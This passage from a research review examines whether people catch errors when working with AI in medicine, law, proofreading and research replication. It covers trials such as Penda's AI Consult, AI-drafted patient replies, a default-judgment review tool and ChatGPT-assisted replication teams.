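(The error rates are approximate, calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report. All but the last column cover March and April.)

AI Consult helped, but the panel still found treatment errors in about half of the visits with AI. Even when the model's final verdict on the treatment was green, the panel found an error 34% of the time. Some of these errors may have been differences of opinion, since pairs of doctors agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors.

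In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians with AI left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as the control group would have. Penda then made the software faster, had colleagues at each clinic coach the others, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at about 40%. Penda made these changes around the same time, so the study cannot show which mattered most. The coaching may also have improved care directly.

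The panel saw only the notes, which were longer when clinicians had AI, so a clinician who did the same examination but recorded more of it could have looked more careful. Clinicians with AI also received fewer red alerts on their first attempt as the study went on, either because they made fewer mistakes or because they learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. GPT-4.1's ratings of the notes showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the larger reduction may be partly due to clinicians writing for an AI reader.

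The checking also took time, and the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI compared with 13.0 without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Patients did not clearly benefit. About a week later, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated by clinicians without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. Patients' later behaviour is also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those whom the panel judged to have received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

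### A later trial found better notes but no clear benefit to patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult again between April and July 2025, this time with patients' health as the main outcome (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

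Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the uncertainty range was from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The effect of AI Consult could have been anywhere from preventing 13 failures per 1,000 patients to causing one. Serious harm is rare in primary care, so a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

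Whether AI help appears to improve care depends on how quality is measured. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often in the AI group. But Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in several specific practices, including using antibiotics correctly for fever and diagnosing high blood pressure. The antibiotic comparison included only 315 patients with a fever, so it could have missed a useful improvement, while the blood pressure comparison included more than 5,000 adults.

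Clinicians often failed to act on good advice. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered 72% of these responses unjustified. Penda's clinicians gave the AI too little weight, as did the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues.

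Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had done so in its earlier rollout. Clinicians spent almost no extra time with patients, which may mean they did less in response to the alerts. The control group may have benefited from AI indirectly, by talking to colleagues who had it. The earlier rollout had ended only four days before the trial began, so any control clinicians who had used AI Consult then may have kept some of what they learned.

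An average can also hide a few important successes. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping to catch a child's serious condition. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and Njeri said that on any other day the child "would have just gone home".

### Doctors missed two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted replies

In many health systems, AI drafts replies to patients' online portal messages, and a doctor edits each draft before sending it. Biro and colleagues tested this checking in a 2025 simulation, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors. The doctors missed 67% of the errors on average, and only one doctor corrected all four.

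Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors:

- One draft misspelled the name of a medicine.
- Another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines.
- A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 65% of doctors missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent each flawed draft unedited. At least a fifth of the doctors must therefore have edited each draft and still left the error in. Someone can edit a draft to improve its wording without checking whether the advice is right.

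Only five of the 20 doctors noticed the worst error, although the child's textbook signs of ketoacidosis were available to them. But the doctors started from a finished reply, and the task didn't require them to decide on their own answer first. The experiment had no group writing replies from scratch, so it cannot show how many doctors would have missed the signs without a draft. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

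Serious errors are probably less common in real drafts than in this experiment, where 22% of drafts had them. Mass General Brigham found that 7% of GPT-4's replies would have been unsafe if left unedited. If doctors missed two-thirds of those, they would send about 47 unsafe replies for every 1,000 drafts. They might miss a larger share, since people miss more of the errors when errors are rare.

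In practice, clinicians have used few AI-drafted replies to patient messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The AI also drafted replies to the many messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots edited nearly all the drafts they used and did not consistently save time, although many felt less burdened.

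Carefully checking an AI draft can take more time than the draft saves. Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts with real replies, using 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply themselves (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026).

### Misleading predictions made nurses worse at spotting emergencies

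In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested how nurses respond when an AI is right, mediocre or badly wrong. Their method, which they call Joint Activity Testing, measures people and the AI together on a range of difficult cases, instead of testing the AI alone or reporting only an average.

In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results either alone, with an AI's prediction of how likely an emergency was, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both.

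AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports a study of how well participants could tell which patients were heading for an emergency. With AI predictions, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the AI was most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when it was most misleading.

A fall of more than 100% means that participants were, on average, more concerned about the patients who were safe than about the emergencies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaided nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. An improvement of 60% would widen the gap to 4.8 points, while a fall of 110% would reverse it to −0.3.

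These figures describe the best and worst cases, so they do not show that AI makes nurses worse overall. If the AI were always as right or as wrong as in those cases, it would improve nurses' average performance as long as it misled them less than about 36% of the time. But the average counts all mistakes equally, and overlooking an emergency is usually much worse than worrying needlessly about a stable patient.

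In the experiment, the nurses followed the AI's misleading predictions on some cases that unaided nurses found easy. Their ability to judge these cases without help should have let them correct the AI.

The nurses could check each prediction against the evidence, but they could already see the prediction when they rated the patients. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the highlighted data, even when that data did not support it. Highlights alone also helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, but their effect was weaker than that of the predictions.

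### Doctors gained little from GPT-4 but much more from GPT-4o after training

Doctors can also ignore an AI that is better than they are. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through written descriptions of patients, and half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. The experimenters scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and their proposed next steps.

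*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had GPT-4 scored far below the model. People who had the strongest models in Merali's experiment also scored far below those models alone. The doctors had the same case descriptions as GPT-4, so missing evidence does not explain the gap. They may have trusted their own first impressions too much, or asked the model poor questions.

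Training doctors to use AI may help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 doctors in Pakistan, run from December 2024 to May 2025. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk abstract, reports a gain of 27.5 percentage points, apparently from this trial, and attributes it to training in how to use AI. But according to its registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, the trial was designed to test the effect of giving GPT-4o to doctors who had already been trained. The result therefore suggests that trained doctors can gain a great deal from AI, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the training. Comparing it with the 2024 trial wouldn't show this either, because the doctors and the model were also different.

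### Training did not protect doctors from planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested how wrong advice from GPT-4o affects doctors' diagnoses. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases. Half could see GPT-4o's original recommendations, and the other half could see versions with errors planted in three of the six cases. The doctors could choose whether to use the recommendations, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

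Doctors with the original advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the partly flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the scores cover all six cases and the flawed advice lowered them only in the three cases with errors, doctors scored about 28 points lower on each of those three. Under the same assumptions, they made about 37 fewer correct first-choice diagnoses per 100 flawed cases.

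The KAUST abstract describes the comparison group as unassisted, but those doctors had GPT-4o's original advice. The trial therefore shows that doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they do worse than with no advice. The earlier trial suggests that trained doctors gain about 28 points from sound advice, so losing 28 points on a flawed case would put them back at about their score without AI. The planted errors may therefore have cancelled the help from AI without making doctors worse than usual, though this is only a rough comparison between two trials. Morey and colleagues' nurses, by contrast, did much worse with misleading predictions than with no AI.

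*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out that an AI meant to improve on current practice will sometimes recommend things that clinicians would not ordinarily do. Clinicians therefore cannot simply reject any advice that surprises them. They have to tell harmful suggestions from better ones, possibly without any explanation from the AI.

Doctors might more easily notice when an AI's advice conflicts with their own reasoning if they commit to an answer first. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (2023), Goh, Bunning and colleagues had 50 US doctors watch a video of a patient with chest pain, answer questions about it, and then reconsider their answers after seeing GPT-4's advice. This design shows which answers doctors changed, but some of the changes could have come from taking a second look rather than from the advice.

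*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that listened to consultations and made suggestions while doctors were still forming their hypotheses. The paper reports signs that doctors relied on the AI too much. At Penda, where AI Consult gave advice only after clinicians had written down a decision, the more obvious problem was that clinicians ignored good advice.

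## Do lawyers and court staff check documents better with AI help?

Doctors checking an AI's advice often have to rely on their own judgement. Many legal checks are simpler, because the reviewer only has to find the answer in the file. AI has clearly helped people with one such check.

When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the company suing can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. The court must first check that the company has met certain legal requirements. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond. The court there receives up to 30,000 default judgment requests a year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted the request. They found that 4% should have failed outright,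 10% should have led to smaller awards, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected first.

### Law students were faster and more accurate with AI

Worledge and colleagues built the Default Assistant, a tool that checks each case against seven requirements. For example, the company must show how much the person owed, when they last made a payment (claims expire after four years), and who has owned the debt since the original lender wrote it off. The evidence can be anywhere in a file that averages about 55 pages.

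For each requirement, the software retrieves the most relevant pages, and GPT-4.1 picks out passages that bear on the requirement. The software then looks for each passage in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model uses the remaining passages to recommend whether to mark the requirement as satisfied, and writes a short explanation with links to the source. The tool therefore can't cite an invented quote, but it can still misread a real one or miss an important page.

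In the trial, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed cases with or without the tool, spending up to ten minutes on each. Worledge and colleagues compared 204 case reviews from each group. Average accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with AI, at about 94% compared with 88%, and students spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, about 37 seconds instead of 49. Students using AI made 62% fewer errors on one requirement, evidence of the amount owed.

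The files contained real defects at their natural frequency, so the trial avoided the problems with planted errors. But the answer key was imperfect. Three law students had independently assessed each case, taking 14 minutes on average, and the trial treated their majority view as correct.

### Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms

The published rates of precision and recall imply these approximate counts, where a false alarm means rejecting a requirement that the company had met:

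| Requirement | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI | False alarms without AI | False alarms with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches the original claim | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Amount owed | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Two others | 0 | – | – | 17 | 7 |
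| **Total** | **89** | **67** | **75** | **145** | **77** |

Students with AI made 76 fewer mistakes, including 68 fewer false alarms. Precision rose from 32% to 49%, and recall rose from 75% to 84%.

Most of the improvement in recall came from one requirement, that the company must not request more than it originally claimed. Recall on that requirement rose from 0.61 to 0.94, or about six more defects out of 18. (Worledge and colleagues describe this as a difference of one or two cases, which doesn't fit their published rates.) On the debtor's address, recall fell from 0.68 to 0.63, a difference of one defect. Across the other requirements, including the address, students found 56 of 71 defects without AI and 58 with it. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that AI reduced false alarms, but much weaker evidence that it helped students find more defects.

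The type of evidence may explain this pattern. When a file contains the debtor's address, the tool can prove it with a quote, which stops a student from wrongly rejecting the case. But it can't quote a missing address, so a student still has to search the file to confirm that defect. Quotes can confirm other defects, such as a company requesting more than it claimed, because the tool can show both amounts.

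Fewer false alarms may not help the Los Angeles court much. It rejected none of a sample of 92 requests on these grounds, although six had defects that should have stopped them. It mainly needs better recall. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI might improve recall more in court than it did in the trial, because the students were already much more willing to reject cases than the court was. Court staff also have less time than the students did and no explicit checklist. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court, which could test this.

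### Students and the AI corrected each other's mistakes

Averaged across the seven requirements, students were about 88% accurate alone, the tool 93%, and the two together 94%. The combination beat both the students and the tool on six of the seven requirements. Its lead over the tool could be due to chance, but adding the students did not lower the tool's average accuracy, whereas in many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone.

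The students and the tool seem to have made different mistakes. Students corrected most of the tool's wrong recommendations. They sometimes followed a wrong recommendation on a question that unaided students got right, but more often the tool helped them answer questions that unaided students got wrong.

The design probably made these corrections easier. Students could open the cited page and check it, whereas the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study had only a probability. Students also had to answer for every requirement, so they couldn't simply edit a list of the AI's comments, as the programmers reviewing code had done. The AI saved the most time, 34%, on the date of last payment, which students had to find by searching several pages of evidence. It saved much less on the chain of ownership, which required more reasoning, and on proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt, which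 was easy to find.

### Highlighting saved time, but summaries did not

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) also found that the form of the help matters. They had 206 law students read three legal complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) and answer questions about the facts and the strength of each case. Each student saw a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both, or neither.

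Highlighting cut the time students took by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. Summaries alone made no difference, and students who had both saved less time than those who had only highlighting. One summary mentioned that a company had wrongly tried to collect a debt, but to answer one of the questions, a student would still have had to look up which state the company had an address in.

The experiment tested reading more than checking. It used only complaints for which two lawyers had approved the AI's summary, so it can't show whether highlighting would mislead people when the AI is wrong. Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier study, closer to checking, in which two legally trained employees reviewed AI-written summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI cut their time per document from 148 seconds to 83. Highlighting the words that also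 appeared in the summary saved no time. The study didn't measure how many errors the employees missed.

Some studies of contract review also leave it unclear whether AI help makes checking more accurate. In one described by Worledge and colleagues, four lawyers saved a lot of time by using AI to check dataset licences, but the researchers did not measure whether accuracy changed. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) had an AI choose which answers about contracts a lawyer needed to review, and estimated that this could save about 30% of review time.

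Other studies compare lawyers with an AI working alone. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) reports that in an earlier test, AI models reviewed contracts at least as accurately as junior lawyers. Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), who work for the legal software company Onit, found in *Better Bill GPT* that the best model made the right decision on up to 92% of legal invoices, compared with at most 72% for experienced lawyers. These results suggest that AI can do some legal checking by itself, but they don't show how well lawyers check with its help.

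### Lawyers keep filing fake citations

Lawyers also have to check what AI writes for them, and some don't do it properly. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. It had 2,334 entries by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

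Many of the first lawyers caught citing invented cases said they hadn't known AI could make cases up, or had assumed it worked like a legal database, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). Others may not have realised how much they were relying on AI. A Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) describes a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary case, which the newspaper understood had come from an AI answer in an internet search.

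Some lawyers cited fake cases again after someone had pointed out the mistake, so ignorance can't explain every case. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which the opposing lawyer noticed six nonexistent cases in a brief. The lawyer who filed it admitted "a serious error" in a reply that cited more fake cases, and the appeal papers contained 23 fake citations in all. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, also filed a corrected brief that cited more fake cases.

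In both examples, a simple search could have caught the mistakes. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, which offers a free tool that checks citations against more than 18 million in its records. But the tool shows only that a case exists. Somebody still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument, and use a separate database to find out whether a later court has overturned it. Only a lawyer who knows the client's case well is likely to notice if the AI has left out the client's best argument.

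These less obvious errors may be becoming more important. A US appeals court said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or false statements of law (quoted in Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In a Delaware case, a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotes but left the false legal claims in the brief (Brinsa 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*).

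### The number of fake citations is not an error rate

Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the decline, but the decline may shrink as more cases come to light. The database had about 712 entries at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly counts go by decision date, the database now has about 940 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases this year.

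Even a complete count of these decisions wouldn't show how well lawyers check AI's work. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It leaves out fakes that lawyers caught before filing and those that neither the other side nor the judge noticed. Calculating the share of fakes that lawyers catch would require counts of both.

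Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023. That is about one in 42,000, but the rate among AI-written filings could be far higher, because most of those 40 million cases may not have involved AI. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That may be true, but the count could also be low because courts miss many of the errors.

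### Checking can use up the time saved in drafting

AI has helped law students draft documents faster, but a lawyer who signs a brief still has to make sure that it is right. *Caveat Lector* (2024) repeats an argument that language models make text almost effortless to produce without making accurate knowledge any easier to obtain. In an invented example, a lawyer takes ten hours to research and write a brief without AI. With AI, prompting and editing take two hours, but the lawyer then has to spend eight hours reading 20 unfamiliar cases at 24 minutes each, so the total is still ten hours.

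*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-written briefs because the court penalties for not checking outweigh the burden of checking. But those penalties are far from certain. Langham (2026) reports 97 fines and 59 disciplinary referrals among the 524 US cases recorded in 2025.

Tools that link each claim to its source could make checking faster. If the lawyer in the example could go straight to the relevant passage and check each case in 12 minutes, checking the brief would take six hours instead of ten. The default judgment trial supports this, since students with linked quotes were both faster and more accurate. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) also notes that lawyers find it hard to verify text from models that provide little information about their sources.

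But a linked source doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The default judgment tool's task was also easier, because everything it needed was in one file. A lawyer checking a brief has to consider all of the law, including cases the AI never mentioned.

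Even if AI makes each check cheaper, courts may have more to check. Worledge and colleagues warn that debt buyers may use AI to file more cases. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates how long better tools can keep reviewers ahead of a growing workload. If the workload grows at an annual rate $g$ and a tool multiplies reviewers' capacity once by $\kappa$, the tool postpones the point at which they fall behind by

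$$\frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln(1+g)}\ \text{years}$$

If the workload grows 30% a year, doubling review capacity offsets 2.6 years of growth. The Default Assistant's 25.9% time saving would let the same staff review about 1.35 times as many cases, which would offset about 14 months of growth. The 30% is only an illustration, and these estimates assume that capacity never rises again. If AI tools keep improving, reviewers fall behind only if the workload grows faster than their capacity.

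### Using AI did not weaken law students' later reasoning

Lawyers who rely on AI to read for them might also understand the law less well, and so become worse at checking. Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with about 100 law students (*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, 2026). Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that they expected students who had used AI to do worse once they lost access to it.

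The students did four tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Pro where they could use AI:

1. They had 75 minutes to read a set of legal sources and write a memo summarising the rule. Half of them used AI.
2. They answered multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources.
3. They wrote a second memo applying the rule to a client's situation, again without AI.
4. They had 20 minutes to revise the second memo, and everyone used AI.

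Students with AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better than other students' memos, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. They did no worse on the questions and wrote better second memos. Schwarcz thinks AI helped them understand the rule. Their advantage in the second memo disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first, which fits this explanation.

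However, Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* points out that students could look at their first memo while writing the second. Those who had used AI therefore had a better memo to refer to, and may have done better for that reason and not because they understood more. The multiple-choice questions are a better test of understanding, and the researchers report only that AI did no harm there.

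Critics on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports argued that the time limit put students without AI at a disadvantage. Schwarcz replied that the sources were only 12 pages long and these students used an average of 69 of their 75 minutes. An average so close to the limit could also mean many of them ran out of time.

The final task was the closest to assisted checking, since students used AI to find and fix problems in their own work. Weak memos improved, but strong ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with little time accepted changes that made precise wording vaguer. Luck in the first round of grades may also explain some of the pattern, because the highest-scoring memos would tend to score lower the second time, and the lowest-scoring ones higher, even if AI had no effect. The trial can't separate these explanations because nobody revised without AI.

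The experiment took about three hours, so it can't show what happens to lawyers who use AI every day for years. Schwarcz still considers a long-term loss of skill a serious risk, particularly for students who start relying on AI before learning to analyse the law themselves.

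## Does AI help people proofread text and check research?

Spelling and grammar checkers helped people correct text long before language models did, and they too did more for weak writers than for strong ones. Dennis Galletta and colleagues asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, with the coloured underlining turned on for some students and off for others. The letter contained five items of each of these kinds:

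- errors that Word flagged
- errors that Word missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out"
- correct passages that Word flagged by mistake

Galletta and colleagues divided the students by their verbal scores on university admissions tests. With the underlining on, the lower-scoring students corrected the flagged errors about as well as the higher-scoring ones. But both groups introduced errors into more correct passages by following Word's bad suggestions. The higher-scoring students also missed about twice as many unflagged errors in the letter as they did without the software, and so lost their advantage over the lower-scoring students.

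The software therefore changed which errors people missed. Its overall effect depends on how many errors it flags correctly, and Galletta and colleagues chose a mix that was hard on it, with only a third of the items in its favour. On that mix, the losses outweighed the gains. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that among the 33 undergraduates, students with higher verbal scores made an average of five errors without the software and 16 with it, while those with lower scores made 12.3 and 17. (These totals go above the 15 planted items, so they apparently include other mistakes.)

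A current language model would flag "role-out", so people would probably do better with one than with Word 2003, though they might still search less carefully for errors it missed. There seem to be no experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which editors or proofreaders corrected the same text with and without a language model, and the nearest recent evidence comes from hospitals.

### Language models match or beat radiologists at proofreading reports

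After reading a scan, a radiologist writes a report. The report may contain typing errors, mix-ups of left and right, or a conclusion that contradicts the description in the same report.

Several studies have compared language models with people at finding such mistakes. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an early one by Gertz and colleagues, who planted errors in 200 reports. In *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) planted errors in reports on head scans. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* covers reports from emergency departments. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) used mistakes that radiologists had made in their ordinary work, as did Wang, Zhang and colleagues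 (2026) in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*.

| Study | Model | Errors the model found | Errors people found | Seconds per report, model | Seconds per report, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gertz and colleagues | GPT-4 | 83% | 80% to 89% | 3.5 | 25 (fastest reader) |
| Kim and colleagues, factual errors | GPT-4 | 89% | 33% to 69% | 16 | 82 to 121 |
| *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* | DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 52% to 53% (residents), 69% to 94% (more senior doctors) | – | – |
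| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 80% (junior), 78% (senior) | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 | 96% | 45% to 67% | 5.8 | 56 to 68 |

The models were always faster and usually found at least as many errors, but some of these comparisons favour them. In Wang and colleagues' study, a radiologist who spotted an error but put it in the wrong one of five categories got no credit. Zhou and colleagues used models, including DeepSeek-R1, to suggest possible errors for the answer key. A senior radiologist made the final decisions, but the key may still have contained more of the errors that DeepSeek-R1 detects easily.

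The task also leaves out some of the most dangerous mistakes. Wang and colleagues gave the model and the radiologists only the text, so neither could tell whether a report omitted a tumour. At work, radiologists would also have the scan and the patient's history.

All of these results compare a model alone with people alone. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the model and the radiologists missed different errors, so they might find more by working together. DeepSeek-R1 found 93% of the errors in wording, compared with 74% for senior radiologists. But it found only 10 of the 19 places (53%) where the author had wrongly added something, while junior radiologists found 84%. If a junior radiologist found the usual 80% of all errors and DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of the rest, both would miss only about 3%. But the radiologist would have to keep searching as carefully as before, which Galletta's stronger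 students did not do.

### Most warnings are wrong when few reports contain errors

Radiologists would also have to deal with false alarms. When Kim and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 10,000 reports that physicians had considered free of errors, it found 96 errors, but only about 5% of its warnings were right, which implies roughly 1,900 warnings. Of the wrong warnings, 14% were still potentially beneficial.

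A second round of checking by the AI can remove many false alarms. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* compares a single prompt with a three-step system, which extracts the relevant parts of a report, looks for errors in them, and then tries to rule out false alarms. The three-step system cut the number of reports a person had to review from 192 to 88 per 1,000, while the number of real errors found stayed at 12 to 14. Precision, the share of flagged reports that contained a real error, rose from 6% to 16%.

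Wang and colleagues report much higher precision. They had Qwen3 check 95,582 reports, of which 4.6% contained an error. Qwen3 caught 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of the reports it flagged did contain one. The higher precision may be partly because Qwen3 is newer than GPT-4 and errors were more common in these reports. At this precision, it would be practical to warn radiologists about every suspected error, but Wang and colleagues did not test how radiologists would respond.

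### A hospital that warned radiologists about errors had fewer of them

The closest thing to a test of assisted proofreading comes from a hospital in Wuhan. *RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each radiology report within seconds of submission and shows the radiologist a pop-up if it finds a problem. The system combines a set of rules with a language model that is much smaller than GPT-4 and was trained on about 1.4 million radiology reports. In a test on 1,000 reports, it found 86% of the errors, and 88% of its warnings were correct.

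The share of finished reports containing an error fell from 4.19% in the year before the hospital introduced RadCLARE to 0.85% in the following 16 months. Most of the improvement was in spelling, but reports that confused left with right also fell, from about 64 to 24 in every 100,000.

The comparison had no control group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the fall in errors. Pan and colleagues also probably used RadCLARE itself to count the errors, because the counts cover more than 1.4 million reports, far too many to check by hand. If so, the fall shows that radiologists usually corrected what the software flagged. Both figures would leave out any errors the software cannot detect, and radiologists could have started missing more of those without anyone noticing.

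### Researchers found fewer serious errors with ChatGPT

Checking a published study takes much longer than proofreading a report and requires understanding the research. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether ChatGPT helps people do this. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, usually of three people, at seven events between February and November 2024. Each team had seven hours to check a study from a leading social science journal, using the original data and code.

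The teams first tried to reproduce selected results by running the original code. Then they looked for errors in the code and data. Finally, they proposed and ran two robustness checks, which test whether a finding holds under different assumptions.

Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned the teams to work in one of three ways. Thirty-three teams worked without AI. Another 35 had an hour of training and could then use ChatGPT as they liked. The last 35 gave the study, code and data to ChatGPT and followed its guidance, and were not supposed to read the files themselves. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

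| | No AI | With ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes taken to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Major errors were those that could affect a study's conclusions, such as a mistake in a main variable. Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many of these as teams without it. The unadjusted difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), but the evidence was stronger after Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for the event, the software and the researchers' seniority (p = 0.006). The adjusted difference was about one major error per team (uncertainty range 0.3 to 1.7). ChatGPT may have drawn attention to minor errors instead, much as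 GPT-4 mostly added minor points to code reviews in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. However, the difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

The shortfall varied by type of error. Teams with ChatGPT found about as many mistakes in data preparation as unaided teams, but fewer in the statistical analysis, where a checker often has to compare the code with what the article describes. The difference in analysis errors could be due to chance. Unaided teams using the statistics program Stata found more major errors than any other group, so they may account for much of the unaided teams' advantage.

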